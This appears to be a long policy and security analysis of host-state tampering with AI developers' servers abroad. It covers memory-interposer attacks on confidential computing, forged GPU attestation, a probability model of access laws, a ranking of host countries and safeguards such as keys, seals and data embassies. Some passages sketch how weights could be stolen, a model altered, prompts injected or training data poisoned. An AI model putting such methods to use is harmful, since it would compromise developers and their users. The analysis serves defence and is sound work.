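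Nvidia's GPUs have their own keys but rely on the main processor to protect the rest of the system. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, lists the Intel, AMD and Arm technologies that can do this. Chuang and colleagues exploited that reliance in an attack on Dstack, Phala Network's tool for running software on TDX machines. They presented a GPU attestation from one computer as coming from another, and so passed Nvidia's check while running an AI chat program with no protection.

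The attack broke the link between Nvidia's statement and the machine actually doing the work, without extracting a key from a GPU or reading a GPU's memory. A tenant whose software tied that statement more tightly to the machine might have caught the substitution, but would still have had to deal with the forged Intel statement.

The wires between processor and GPU have better protection. The newer method encrypts that link in hardware, specifically to resist physical attacks, but the processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it. In the older method, software encrypts the data and leaves it in shared memory for the GPU to collect. The virtual machine holds the keys for that exchange, so an agent who could read its memory might also be able to decrypt the traffic. Chuang and colleagues don't report trying this.

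There is little independent evidence about the GPUs themselves. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) relied on public information it called "fragmented and incomplete", and only one component, a driver module, was open source. The paper identifies some weaknesses, which were reported to Nvidia, and offers informed guesses about the parts that couldn't be tested. The lack of a published physical attack on GPU memory may therefore reflect how few outsiders understand the memory's protections as well as how strong those protections are.

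### Why chip makers exclude physical attacks

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the day TEE.fail became public, states that the company plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel had taken the same position on Battering RAM and WireTap. It cited its own 2021 paper, which had already stated that position, and declined to list the attacks as official vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the position and adds fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 to the list of affected processors.

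The companies have a reasonable engineering case against stronger memory encryption. It reduces speed and capacity, and AI customers want a lot of both. Most buyers of server chips also keep them in guarded buildings, where they worry far more about hackers and other customers' software than about physical tampering. Even if the memory wires were perfectly protected, an expert who could take the machine apart would have other ways in.

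Existing processors probably can't be fully repaired. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change how its current chips encrypt memory. Against the Battering RAM attack, Intel recommends an optional integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, which makes it harder to redirect memory access. This mode doesn't seem to help against an attacker who only observes memory traffic, because he changes nothing. In September 2026, Sakurai wrote that waiting for robust hardware fixes was unrealistic.

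Tenants buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator, but the chip makers rely on the operator to keep intruders away from the hardware. Intel is fairly open about this in its technical notice, which advises customers to "understand the physical protection properties" of the machines they trust. NVIDIA is less careful in its advertising. *Confidential AI Solutions* promises to keep models and prompts isolated "across the entire AI lifecycle." A news article, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, criticized "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among companies that sell or use the technology.

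Chuang and colleagues obtained the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain project. Secret Network responded that fitting such equipment is "effectively impossible in a data center" because certified cloud providers control and monitor access. These controls, like the location certificates that Secret Network now supports, protect well against a hobbyist but poorly against an attacker whom the state has ordered the cloud provider to let in.

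More customers are coming to depend on confidential computing. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 75 percent of organizations said they were adopting it, though one of the survey's two sponsors was the industry body that promotes the technology.

Some attacks on attestation don't require opening the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, cites a 2026 paper on a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the attestation key on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processor. An operator could use such an attack on servers it already runs, without sending anyone into the data hall. A tenant could avoid this risk by refusing Milan machines, but the interposer attacks work on most of the newer processors it might rent instead.

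### Stealing weights and altering a model

A thief needs to steal the weights only once, and he doesn't have to read them out of memory, which would be slow with a probe on a single module. He could copy the encrypted drive on one visit, recover its key from memory on another, and decrypt the weights somewhere else. An encryption key is typically 32 bytes long, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The published attacks recovered attestation and signing keys, which are somewhat different targets from a disk key, but the attacks on Secret Network and AMD show that an attacker can also get a program's own secrets.

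Researchers have also recovered a model's weights by observing encrypted memory, in a 2024 attack called HyperTheft, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. The method may not work on a leading AI model, which is vastly larger than the models academics usually test.

To alter a model, an agent must be able to write data, not just read it. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the WireTap researchers described their attack as mainly a threat to confidentiality and Battering RAM as mainly a threat to integrity, because it lets someone change data. But Battering RAM worked on DDR4 memory, so the published attack that could write to memory directly doesn't apply to the newest servers.

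An agent who can write to the server's memory would still have to find the weights there and know which of billions of numbers to change so that the model misbehaved when he wanted and worked normally otherwise. A stolen copy of the weights would help, because he could test changes on it in private. The change would disappear when the server restarted and loaded a clean copy from disk. A popular service runs many copies of its model on different servers, so changing one copy would affect only some of the answers.

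Forged attestation would give the operator a much easier method than altering the weights. If the developer's whole service were running on an unprotected machine, the operator could change what went in and out of the model, for example by adding a hidden instruction to certain users' prompts. French police used EncroChat's servers in a similar way. These changes would also be easier to reverse if the developer became suspicious.

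A state that alters a model has to keep the change hidden for as long as it wants to use the model. The developer can send test questions and compare the answers with those from its own copy at home, and a user may post a strange reply online. An agent who has stolen the weights can remove his equipment and leave nothing for such a test to detect. A change made during training would last longer because it would become part of the finished weights, but the agent would have to know how the training worked and get the change past any tests the developer ran before release.

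### From the laboratory to an AI cluster

The three attacks targeted plug-in memory modules. A modern AI chip keeps its working data in high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same sealed package as the GPU and has no slot where an attacker could insert a board. This memory is also extremely fast, at about 22 terabytes per second for each of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, according to VentureBeat, nearly three times the speed of the previous generation. A probe would have to reach connections inside the package without breaking the chip, and none of the three teams tried this.

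This protects the weights while the GPU is using them, but not necessarily the keys. Many AI servers pair their GPUs with Intel or AMD processors that use ordinary memory modules. Nvidia's DGX B300, for example, uses a Xeon 6, which is on Intel's list of affected chips. Nvidia's densest Blackwell racks use Nvidia's own main processors, with memory soldered to the board. The published attacks didn't cover those processors, and fitting an interposer there would mean removing and replacing memory chips, which takes much longer than swapping a module.

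Laboratory conditions also helped the researchers, who had their own machine, could restart it after every mistake and knew what it was running. An agent in a data center would face a tenant's unfamiliar software and a workload spread over many servers. TEE.fail also requires connecting a bench instrument to the machine. The instrument is difficult to leave in a crowded rack, so the attack is better suited to extracting a key during a short visit than to months of monitoring. The Battering RAM board is small enough to stay in place.

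The developer would also see the server go down. One missing machine can stop a large training run, so the developer's engineers would want to know why. The operator could plausibly blame a hardware failure, because these are common in large clusters. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, and it attributed most of them to faulty hardware. A failed memory module wouldn't look unusual, and the developer would normally ask the operator's technicians to replace it.

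## How far the laws change the chance of tampering

A host state can reach a foreign developer's server without an access law, by bribing a technician, altering the machine at customs before delivery, or sending in an agent posing as a contractor. A law that compels the operator to help gives the state another method. How much the law adds to the risk of tampering depends largely on how well the state could tamper without it.

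### A simple model

Let w be the chance that the state wants to tamper with a particular developer's servers during the lease. If it does, let c be the chance that it can reach them covertly, without the operator, and l the chance that it can reach them through its legal powers. Let s be the chance that its agents, once they reach the servers, succeed in copying the weights or leaving a working device behind, whichever they intend.

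The state stays out only if both routes fail. If the routes are independent, so that failure on one makes failure on the other neither more nor less likely, the chance that both fail is (1 − c)(1 − l). The chance of tampering is then

w × s × [1 − (1 − c)(1 − l)]

Without the law only the covert route remains, and the chance is w × s × c. Subtracting this from the first expression gives what the law adds:

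w × s × l × (1 − c)

No one has measured these quantities for any country, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose w is 0.2, s is 0.5 and l is 0.6. In a well-guarded data center, where c is 0.3, the law raises the chance of tampering from 3 percent to 7.2 percent. In a badly guarded one, where c is 0.9, it raises the chance only from 9 percent to 9.6 percent.

The law therefore adds the most risk where covert entry is hard. Shah and Feldman think tampering is much easier overseas than in the United States because oversight is weaker, which in this model is mainly a claim about c. If they are right, some foreign colocation halls would be risky under any law. A developer that pays for better guards lowers its total risk, but the law then accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk. In the example, that share is about 58 percent at the well-guarded site and 6 percent at the badly guarded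 one.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The model gives both routes the same chance of success, although an operator under orders can point out the right rack, explain the downtime and let the agents come back. Suppose s is 0.5 after a covert entry but 0.8 with the operator's help, and the state tries the legal route first. The chance of tampering becomes

w × [l × 0.8 + (1 − l) × c × 0.5]

This gives a 10.8 percent chance of tampering at the well-guarded site and 13.2 percent at the badly guarded one. The law now adds 4.2 percentage points even where covert entry is easy, because a state that could have broken in anyway tampers more effectively with the operator's help.

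Repeat visits could raise s in the same way. If each visit had an independent 0.5 chance of success, three visits would give a 0.875 chance of at least one success. In practice the gain would be smaller, since an agent who fails because the memory is soldered to the board will probably fail again for the same reason.

The legal and covert routes may also be linked. A technician who would obey an order might also have taken a bribe, and a camera that the developer controls could expose either a burglar or an officer with a warrant. If, as far as the numbers allow, the legal route worked only where the covert one would have worked too, the chance of tampering at the well-guarded site would be 6 percent instead of 7.2. But a site with excellent locks and an obedient manager would keep out burglars but admit officials. If every site were like that, the chance could reach 9 percent.

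| Percentage points the law adds | Covert entry is hard (c = 0.3) | Covert entry is easy (c = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent routes, equal success | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Routes overlap as much as possible | 3 | 0 |
| Routes overlap as little as possible | 6 | 1 |
| Operator's help raises success to 0.8 | 7.8 | 4.2 |

A law can also change w. Officials who would never approve a burglary might approve a routine request to an operator. But a service that can lawfully demand a copy of users' prompts has less reason to open a server. This probably does little to protect encrypted model weights, because a copied disk wouldn't reveal them.

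### Does the wording of the law matter?

Some specialists in Chinese law doubt that the wording of the law changes much. Before the amendments to China's Counterespionage Law took effect, the American legal scholar Jerome Cohen wrote in *New Regulations on Discipline from CCP's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection*, a page of short commentaries, that the secret police are "free to ignore" that law, or any other Chinese law, when they think it desirable. He expected that the courts would not control the Counterespionage Law's enforcement.

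In his 2024 essay, *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*, Jeremy Daum, who founded the website China Law Translate, questions whether Article 7 was meant to make people actively help gather or share information. He notes that the article has no enforcement mechanism of its own and that its phrase "according to law" may bring in other statutes, such as the personal information law. But he accepts that none of this stops China from spying, and that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request.

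Daum thinks foreign critics exaggerate what the law demands of companies, while Cohen thinks the law does little to restrain the police. But both imply that the intelligence services could get an operator's help without Article 7.

The model can include that possibility. Let p be the chance that informal pressure would get the state in through the operator if there were no statute. The law then adds only

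w × s × (1 − c) × (l − p)

With the earlier numbers for a well-guarded site, the law raises the chance of tampering by 3.5 percentage points if p is 0.1, but by 0.7 points if p is 0.5. Most of the disagreement about the law's text is a disagreement about the value of p. The Government of Canada paper found that the 2017 law codified existing practice, which supports a high value for Chinese companies.

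One reply is that a law makes it easier for an intelligence service to ask for help. Without one, an officer has to bribe, threaten or persuade a manager, who might complain to a more powerful official. A law lets the officer send a subordinate with a standard form instead, so the service can make many more requests. Tanner called the obligations in the Intelligence Law ill-defined and open-ended, and that vagueness also makes asking easier.

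A law also takes away the operator's best ground for refusing. Suppose an American company runs a data center abroad, and the local intelligence service asks the manager there to open a customer's server. Lawyers at headquarters will ask for the legal basis. If there isn't one, the company can refuse and tell the customer. But if a law requires the company to comply, refusing is illegal, and officials can punish its employees in the country.

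Secrecy laws also give witnesses more reason to keep quiet. A technician who sees an officer bribe a colleague may be able to report it, but if the officer is acting under a secrecy law, the technician commits an offense by talking. The technician may also face more than the penalties in the intelligence statute. Cohen pointed out that Chinese investigators can hold a suspect incommunicado for six months before conventional criminal procedure begins, and he thought that espionage cases lacked basic due process even after that.

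Cohen's remark is a stronger reason to doubt the law's protections than its duties, because officers who can ignore the limits on their own powers can still enforce the duties on everyone else. A developer should therefore give little weight to a clause that forbids officials to exceed their powers, and more to one that requires the data-center operator to assist.

Chinese companies have acted as if the wording of the law matters. In 2018 the telecom manufacturer Huawei submitted a Chinese law firm's opinion that the Intelligence Law didn't apply to its subsidiaries and employees outside China. A Swedish law firm concluded the next year that the law could apply to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, though the firm relied on a literal reading of the law in English. Huawei had a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers, so the opinion it submitted is better evidence of how the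 law affects those customers than of how it affects intelligence officers.

The argument that a law's wording matters is stronger in democracies, where a company can win in court on that wording, as an American company did in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 2022. If operators in a country normally refuse informal requests, a new statute can greatly raise the chance of tampering.

### What restrains a host state

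A state that could open a server may still decide that the risk isn't worth it. It has to weigh the expected gain against the expected loss, which is the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss discovery would cause. For example, a 10 percent chance of losing $10 billion in investment is an expected loss of $1 billion. If a secrecy duty halves the chance of discovery, it also halves the expected loss, so a law that both gives the state access and requires secrecy makes tampering less risky for the state.

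Countries that want data centers have a lot to lose from a reputation for tampering. The Carnegie Endowment ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive hosts, largely because major projects move fastest there. But Carnegie calculates that a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A host could presumably fall just as quickly if its reputation for tampering led every tenant to add months of security work.

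Tenants might tolerate some suspicion of tampering because delay is expensive. Carnegie estimates that starting a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its value. A company that values speed so highly may not leave a fast host country because of a server fault that it can't prove was deliberate.

A developer's threat to leave also weakens once the data center is built. Brookings warns that a host can gain leverage over the United States if much of the American AI industry comes to depend on sites abroad, because relocation is expensive. Developers should therefore negotiate protections before construction, when the host state still wants the investment.

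The risk of losing foreign investment restrains China less than some other host countries. *Security Over Growth* (2025), an essay on China's data laws in the student magazine *China Hands*, says the Communist Party now adjusts economic development to fit its aims for political stability and national security. Since 2020 the party has disciplined private companies with successive waves of regulation. A government that accepted the economic costs of doing so might also accept losing some foreign cloud customers, especially if it thought tampering would help Chinese AI companies catch up.

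Chip supply is a stronger restraint on countries that can't make their own chips. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) describes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory. The researchers compare such a country to one that buys combat aircraft it can't build, since a supplier can cut off either one. The comparison fits the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan well, but China less well. China still has something to lose, because Washington approved sales of certain advanced chips to customers in mainland China in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

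Congress may write chip export controls into law and require location tracking in exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed bills to do so in 2026, and senators added versions of them to the annual defense bill. Like the trackers proposed for the UAE, location tracking would deter smuggling better than tampering.

The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, argues that other countries responded to Article 7 by scrutinizing Chinese citizens and companies. The piece goes well beyond the law's text in claiming that it compels everyone to steal secrets, but the reaction shows that a broad law can harm a state before anyone catches the state using it. The prospect of such harm may do little to deter China from using the law, since China has already suffered much of it and could undo some of it only by persuading foreigners that it doesn't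 use the power.

Allies have more to lose by tampering with each other's models, including shared intelligence and military support, and less need to do it. A British or Australian agency that wanted to know about an American model could ask the American government or the developer. But Brookings cautions that even close allies have their own legal and intelligence systems, which don't always match American interests. An alliance also lowers w only for developers from its member countries.

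All of these restraints could fail in a crisis. China amended its National Defense Mobilization Law in August 2026, effective October 1. The law lets the legislature's standing committee put the economy, including foreign assets, on a war footing if it sees a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity or security. A government preparing for war would care less about next year's chip shipments, and a foreign developer might have no time to remove its weights. An estimate of w based on years of peacetime business would then be far too low.

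### Training and inference

Developers use data centers to train models and to run them for users, which is called inference. Brookings notes that location matters much less for training than for inference, because users get answers faster from a nearby data center. A developer can therefore keep training out of a risky country with fairly little disadvantage, but users in that country will get somewhat slower answers if it serves them from abroad.

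Training sites are probably more attractive targets. Besides the weights, they hold training data and the software the developer uses to build its next model. Brookings groups research inference with training, since a developer may run an unreleased model thousands of times while improving it. A site's label is therefore a poor guide to its risk, because an "inference" cluster that researchers use could hold a more valuable model than the public has.

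An agent who wants to alter a model also has more to gain during training. Help Net Security cites research that found that corrupting a large model takes a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, regardless of the size of the training set. An agent who could write to the stored data might therefore need to change very little of it. That raises s, but only if he can get past the encryption and the developer doesn't detect the change before release.

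Inference creates more opportunities for theft because each site needs a copy of the weights. If a developer serves users from five host countries, and each has an independent 3 percent chance of stealing the model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent. If the laws raise each country's chance to 7.2 percent, the total is about 31 percent. Adding a sixth country with a broad access law would increase the risk to the same weights, since one theft is enough. By contrast, an agent who changes answers on one inference server affects only that server's users.

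Developers mostly have to decide for themselves where and how to store model weights. A US rule of January 2025 would have restricted where companies could store weights and required them to use separate servers, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead. A cautious developer could train at home and put only smaller or older models in countries where it distrusts the law. This would limit what the state could steal, but users there would get worse answers.

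### Local and foreign operators

The operator's nationality affects the chance of tampering more than it affects what the law requires. A local company depends on the host government for its permits and often its contracts, and its owners live within reach of the police. A foreign operator can refer a decision to headquarters, where managers face other laws and may lose customers worldwide if they cooperate secretly. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operate 48 percent of data-center projects outside the United States, weighted by investment, so in many places the host would be dealing with an American company.

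*America's AI Exports Program*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government favor exporting American-run cloud services over selling hardware alone, particularly to countries that aren't close American allies. It describes the cloud services as more secure and quicker to deploy. The security argument is convincing because a host state that doesn't own the data center can't quietly instruct the staff there as an owner could. It's less convincing if the American company hires local technicians, since the state can order one of them to help without telling headquarters.

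Foreign ownership offers even less protection in China. Rush Doshi (2024), a former White House official, told a US Senate committee that the Communist Party can place cells in foreign-owned companies. A cell is meant to align a company with the state's objectives, so its members could pass on a request informally. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) says Chinese authorities could also penalize foreign companies and individuals for ordinary business activities that they consider espionage. A foreign manager in China might therefore be nearly as easy to pressure as a Chinese one.

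A law probably adds more risk when it applies to a foreign operator than when it applies to a state-owned company. A foreign operator would often refuse an informal request, so p starts low and a statute can raise it further. A company such as G42 may do as its owner asks without any statute. A foreign operator still makes the tenant safer overall, but the tenant's safety then depends more on what the law allows.

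### Ranking the host states

Brookings planned to publish more papers in the nine months after August 2026, including work on how access powers vary from close allies to adversaries. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google has an interest in where governments let it build. The August paper raises the question of which workloads belong in which countries but doesn't rank any of them.

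The ranking below orders countries by how much their laws add to the chance that the state gains access to a server. It is a qualitative judgment based on the laws and their enforcement. It assumes that a private local company operates the data center, that the developer is independent of any government, and that every state has an equally strong interest in the model.

| Rank | Host state | Main reasons | Confidence |
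|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | China | Officers can enter and examine equipment; everyone must assist and keep quiet; no outside approval | Medium, because pressure might work without the laws |
| 2 | Russia | The FSB can enter on its own suspicion; organizations must assist, though individuals need not | Medium, for the same reason |
| 3 | India | Anyone in charge of a computer must provide access when officials order it, or risk seven years in prison | Medium; the power concerns information, not altering machines |
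| 4 | Australia | Agencies can require installation and concealment without a judge | Medium; the limits might protect a widely used model |
| 5 | United Arab Emirates | Broad security powers, no appeal and control over technicians' permits | Low, because the security law is unpublished |
| 6 | Kazakhstan | Security officers have a right of entry | Low; a data center's duty to help is unclear |
| 7 | Britain | Warrants allow entry and interference, but a judge must approve hacking and warrants must be specific | Medium |
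| 8 | Saudi Arabia and Qatar | Assistance duties mainly concern information and networks | Low, because informal power may matter more |
| 9 | United States | A secret search needs a judge and a target tied to a foreign power | Fairly high for an independent developer |
| 10 | Germany | Secret entry needs prior approval and a narrow purpose | Low, because the power is new |

China's rank is the most open to dispute. If Cohen is right that the intelligence services could get the same help without a statute, China's laws add little, and India or Australia should rank first because a private operator there would have good grounds to refuse without a legal duty to help. China still ranks first here because its laws also reach foreign-run sites and silence witnesses, which informal pressure does less reliably.

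The Emirati ranking would fall if G42 operated the site, because ownership already gives the state most of what the law could add. But the developer would be in more danger. Saudi Arabia's ranking could also change. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* describes a Saudi draft law, opened for consultation in April 2025, that would let some data centers operate exclusively under a guest country's law. The law would reduce l on paper, but the crown prince would still have influence over Humain.

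Ranking the countries by overall danger would give a different order, because states want some developers' models more than others. An American developer should still prefer Sydney to Abu Dhabi, even though Australia's law ranks higher, because Australia's service has less reason to steal from it and a close intelligence partnership to protect. For a Chinese developer, the United States could be among the riskiest hosts in the table. American agencies would have a stronger motive, and if the Chinese government directed and controlled the company, they could also ask a judge to authorize a secret search.

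## Safeguards that still work when the operator is compelled

A developer that rents servers in one of these countries can test each safeguard by assuming that the host state has ordered the operator's staff to help its agents and keep quiet. Any safeguard that depends on the operator refusing the order or reporting it fails this test. Safeguards that the developer controls from outside the country are more likely to pass.

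### Contracts

An operator's promise to tell the developer about government access fails when the law requires secrecy. A manager who keeps the promise risks prison, whereas the company would owe at most damages for breaking it.

A court in the host state is unlikely to punish an operator for breaching a contract in order to obey local law, and foreign courts may also excuse the breach. In *Ralli Brothers v Compañía Naviera Sota y Aznar* (1920), an English court refused to enforce the part of a freight payment, due in Barcelona, that exceeded a Spanish legal limit. English courts generally won't enforce a contractual duty that is illegal in the place where it must be performed. An operator in Shanghai could argue that this rule covers a contractual notice it would have had to send from there.

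A clause on contesting orders is more useful because it doesn't require the operator to disclose anything. It can oblige the operator to ask for the order in writing, have a lawyer check it, use every appeal before complying, and request permission to tell the tenant. The developer should offer to pay for this, since the operator has less at stake. But the clause only helps where there is a procedure for contesting orders, as there is in the United States but not in China or under Russia's SORM.

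Some companies regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret orders, and stop publishing it when they get one. This might work in Australia, where a notice can't require a false statement, although a court might treat stopping as an illegal disclosure. In China, an officer could tell the operator to keep publishing the statement.

Contracts protect the developer best when they give it rights it can use itself. The developer could reserve the right to inspect its racks without notice, send its own engineers for every repair, and keep every failed drive and memory module. If the operator suddenly refuses an inspection it has always allowed, the developer gets a warning without anyone having to break a secrecy law.

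### People, cages and cameras

The 2024 RAND study of model theft grades defenses from Security Level 1 (SL1) to SL5. SL3 requires the developer or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner, to handle physical security. It also requires sweeps of the premises for unauthorized devices about once a month. SL4, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state hacking groups, requires at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. One or even two people should not be able to reach the machines without further approval.

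If the developer replaces the operator's guards with its own, the new guards are still subject to the host country's law. A Chinese guard has the same duty to assist the intelligence services no matter who employs him, and a foreign guard in Abu Dhabi needs an Emirati residence permit. Engineers who fly in for short visits are harder to silence. The host state can question or deport them, but once they are home it can't easily punish them for talking.

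Two-person rules have a similar weakness. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force that includes security staff from AI companies, requires two fully vetted people to be present at all times in the most sensitive areas and to escort everyone else. This works well against bribery, because an agent has to corrupt both people, but a legal order can bind both at once if they are local. The developer should therefore pair a local technician with someone whose home and employer are abroad. Officers could send that person out of the room, but this would warn the developer.

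A locked cage around the racks keeps out a curious technician, but officers with a legal power to enter can have it opened or cut. The landlord may also have a spare key in case of fire.

Cameras that send video abroad are a better safeguard, provided the developer treats a lost feed as a break-in, because the operator can cut the power or the network connection and blame a fault. The developer can respond by withholding its encryption keys until its own engineer has inspected the machines. But cameras are a security risk, because a hacked one could record a screen. The SL5 draft bans cameras and wireless devices from its most sensitive rooms, so a developer following it would have to watch the doors and corridors instead.

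### Keys and seals

If the developer keeps its encryption keys in its home country, nobody in the host state can hand them over. An operator that receives a lawful order can then truthfully say that it can't decrypt the disk, which is much safer for its staff than refusing to. The arrangement fails if the developer's local subsidiary can request the keys, because officials can order the subsidiary to request them.

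An interposer could still expose the key while the model runs, but the developer decides after each restart whether to release it again. The developer could refuse after any unexplained outage until it has examined the machine, but memory modules fail often in a large cluster, so it would be paying for many idle servers.

RAND recommends that at SL4, the protected part of the chip generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it. At SL5, nobody should be able to recover a lost key, so no employee could surrender it, even under threat. If the chip failed, the developer would lose only that encrypted copy and could send another from its home country.

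Confidential computing is only as secure as the chip it runs on. RAND requires confidential computing that resists physical attack, but Thiergart and colleagues found in 2026 that commercial chip makers still weren't designing their chips to do so.

Seals and tamper-evident cases show that someone has opened a server but don't prevent it, and they work only if an honest person checks them. An operator under a secrecy duty would report that every seal was intact, even if one had been broken. The developer can get around this by using seals with a random pattern, photographing them when it installs the server, and having visiting engineers compare the seals with the photographs. The SL5 draft also calls for X-rays and electrical tests of critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards. These tests could reveal a device that customs officers added before delivery.

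Other enclosures erase the keys when they detect tampering. This doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, because a sensor triggers the erasure before anyone can order it stopped. The SL5 draft requires tamper protection around an AI chip's computing cores and memory, where data is unencrypted, and suggests erasure as one possible response. Developers can't add this protection to existing chips, and the draft warns that new hardware security features take years to develop.

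Automatic erasure could also get local staff into trouble. If officers opened a server in Shanghai and it erased its keys, they might accuse the technician beside them of obstructing intelligence work. He could answer that he didn't design the system. A developer that installs such a system should consider the risk to local staff.

### Vouching for a server's location

Attestation doesn't show where a chip is, so tenants have to trust the site where the server is located (*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, 2025).

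A cloud company can itself vouch for where a protected program is running. *TEE engineering Part 1* explains that customers of Microsoft's attestation service verify a signature from Microsoft stating that the program is running in its cloud. Like the certificates Sakurai suggests, this doesn't help if the company has to let agents open one of its own machines.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes combining the chip maker's proof with a second one from the data center, for example from a separate security chip in the server. It treats the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" because it assumes tampering would damage the data center's reputation. Legal compulsion reverses those incentives, since the operator could lose its license by refusing, and a secrecy duty protects its reputation if it complies.

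An industry alliance also uses the name Proof of Cloud for a separate scheme that relies on witnesses, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Its members check machines through audits and visits, then link each machine's hardware identity to a location in a public registry. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* compares the hardware identity to a car's identification number. zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance, says that several members must sign each entry and none can change it alone.

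With the registry, as with a developer's own list of accepted chips, a state has to attack a listed machine in the data center, and an order to the operator gives it the opportunity to do so. A host state might struggle to make members in several countries sign a false entry, but it doesn't need one, because the machine is still at its registered location.

*Mind the Gap*, a paper from the blockchain research group Flashbots, describes Platform Ownership Endorsement, an announced Intel feature meant to address physical attacks. If it lets the owner vouch for a processor, a colocation tenant could vouch for its own machines without relying on the data-center operator. But the endorsement would remain valid after someone else opened the case, unless the owner noticed and withdrew it.

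### Data centers designed to resist states

RAND's SL5 is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. In 2024 RAND said that reaching SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the experts it interviewed thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

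At SL4, one of RAND's measures uses hardware to limit the data leaving the protected area to perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3 kilobytes per second. At four bytes per token, all users together would get about 800 tokens per second, far too few for a popular chatbot. The limit would stop a hacker from sending the weights out over the network, but not someone from carrying them out on a disk. A compelled technician could also replace a cable that enforced the limit.

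By August 2026, RAND was more optimistic. Its design for secure inference data centers aims for SL5, and RAND says developers can build them now with proven technology, including one-way data links. The design is only for running finished models, and its fixed software and limited connections rule out many ordinary uses. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

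The SL5 task force hopes AI companies will be able to reach this level for training as well by 2028 or 2029. It bases its building designs on American standards for rooms that hold classified intelligence. It hasn't settled whether private companies can vet their own staff well enough or need the government's help.

Vetting employees is much harder abroad. An American developer in Virginia could ask its own government for help, but in Shanghai the government with the best information about local employees is also the one the developer fears. Most of the SL5 measures would still make tampering harder there, but the developer would be using them against the government that licenses the building and can arrest the guards.

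### Agreements between states

The host state can also promise another state that it won't use its powers. It does this for a data embassy, by agreeing to treat all or part of a data center as under the other state's law.

Estonia wanted copies of its government data abroad in case an attack disabled its servers at home. In Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, law professor Ian Walden doubts that host states would treat a server rack like a consulate under ordinary diplomatic rules. Estonia didn't want to be the first to test the question in court, so it signed a treaty with Luxembourg in June 2017. Monaco followed with a site that opened in July 2021, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

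Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission, 2018) covers private companies as well as governments. *Projet de loi* (Chambre des Députés, 2017), the bill that approved the Estonian treaty, includes the treaty's text.

| | Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg | Bahrain's decree |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | The Estonian state | Foreign cloud customers from countries that Bahrain's cabinet approves |
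| Building | Officials need Estonia's permission to enter, except in emergencies | Not covered |
| Equipment | Immune from legal process | Not covered |
| Data | Exempt from search and seizure | Only the customer's home country has jurisdiction |
| Operator's staff | No immunity | Not covered |
| Remedy for a breach | Binding arbitration between the states | None specified |
| How protection ends | 24 months after either side gives notice | 120 days after the cabinet's exclusion of a country or data center takes effect |

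The Estonian treaty is the stronger of the two because it protects the room and the machines. Luxembourg's government told its parliament that the site isn't legally an embassy, and Luxembourg's law applies where the treaty has no provision. Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, therefore overstated the site's status when he called it "our territory, our jurisdiction" (Euronews, 2019).

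The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation notes that Luxembourg's government also owns the data center. The host state is therefore the operator too, and its employees have no immunity. If a technician opened a rack on an official's instructions, Luxembourg would almost certainly be in breach of the treaty, but Estonia could respond only if it found out. The emergency exception could be used to disguise the entry, because the treaty presumes Estonia's consent in a fire. Arbitration might take years, and the treaty sets no penalty or compensation.

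The treaty works mainly because Luxembourg has little reason to break it. The two countries are allies in the EU and NATO, and Luxembourg wants to attract more such customers. A treaty with the same terms would give less protection if the host state badly wanted the data on the servers.

An AI developer would qualify more easily in Bahrain. The decree covers software, data and the results of a customer's computations, so it should cover model weights and prompts. If Bahrain had approved both the United States and the data center, an American company's content would be subject only to American authorities, and a Bahraini officer who ordered the operator to copy the weights would exceed Bahrain's jurisdiction.

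But the decree doesn't keep that officer out of the building. He could enter under another law, perhaps to examine the operator's own equipment, and be within reach of the developer's servers. The decree also doesn't require anyone to tell the customer about Bahraini access. Its only notice rule requires an operator that receives an order from the customer's home country to send a copy to Bahrain's attorney general.

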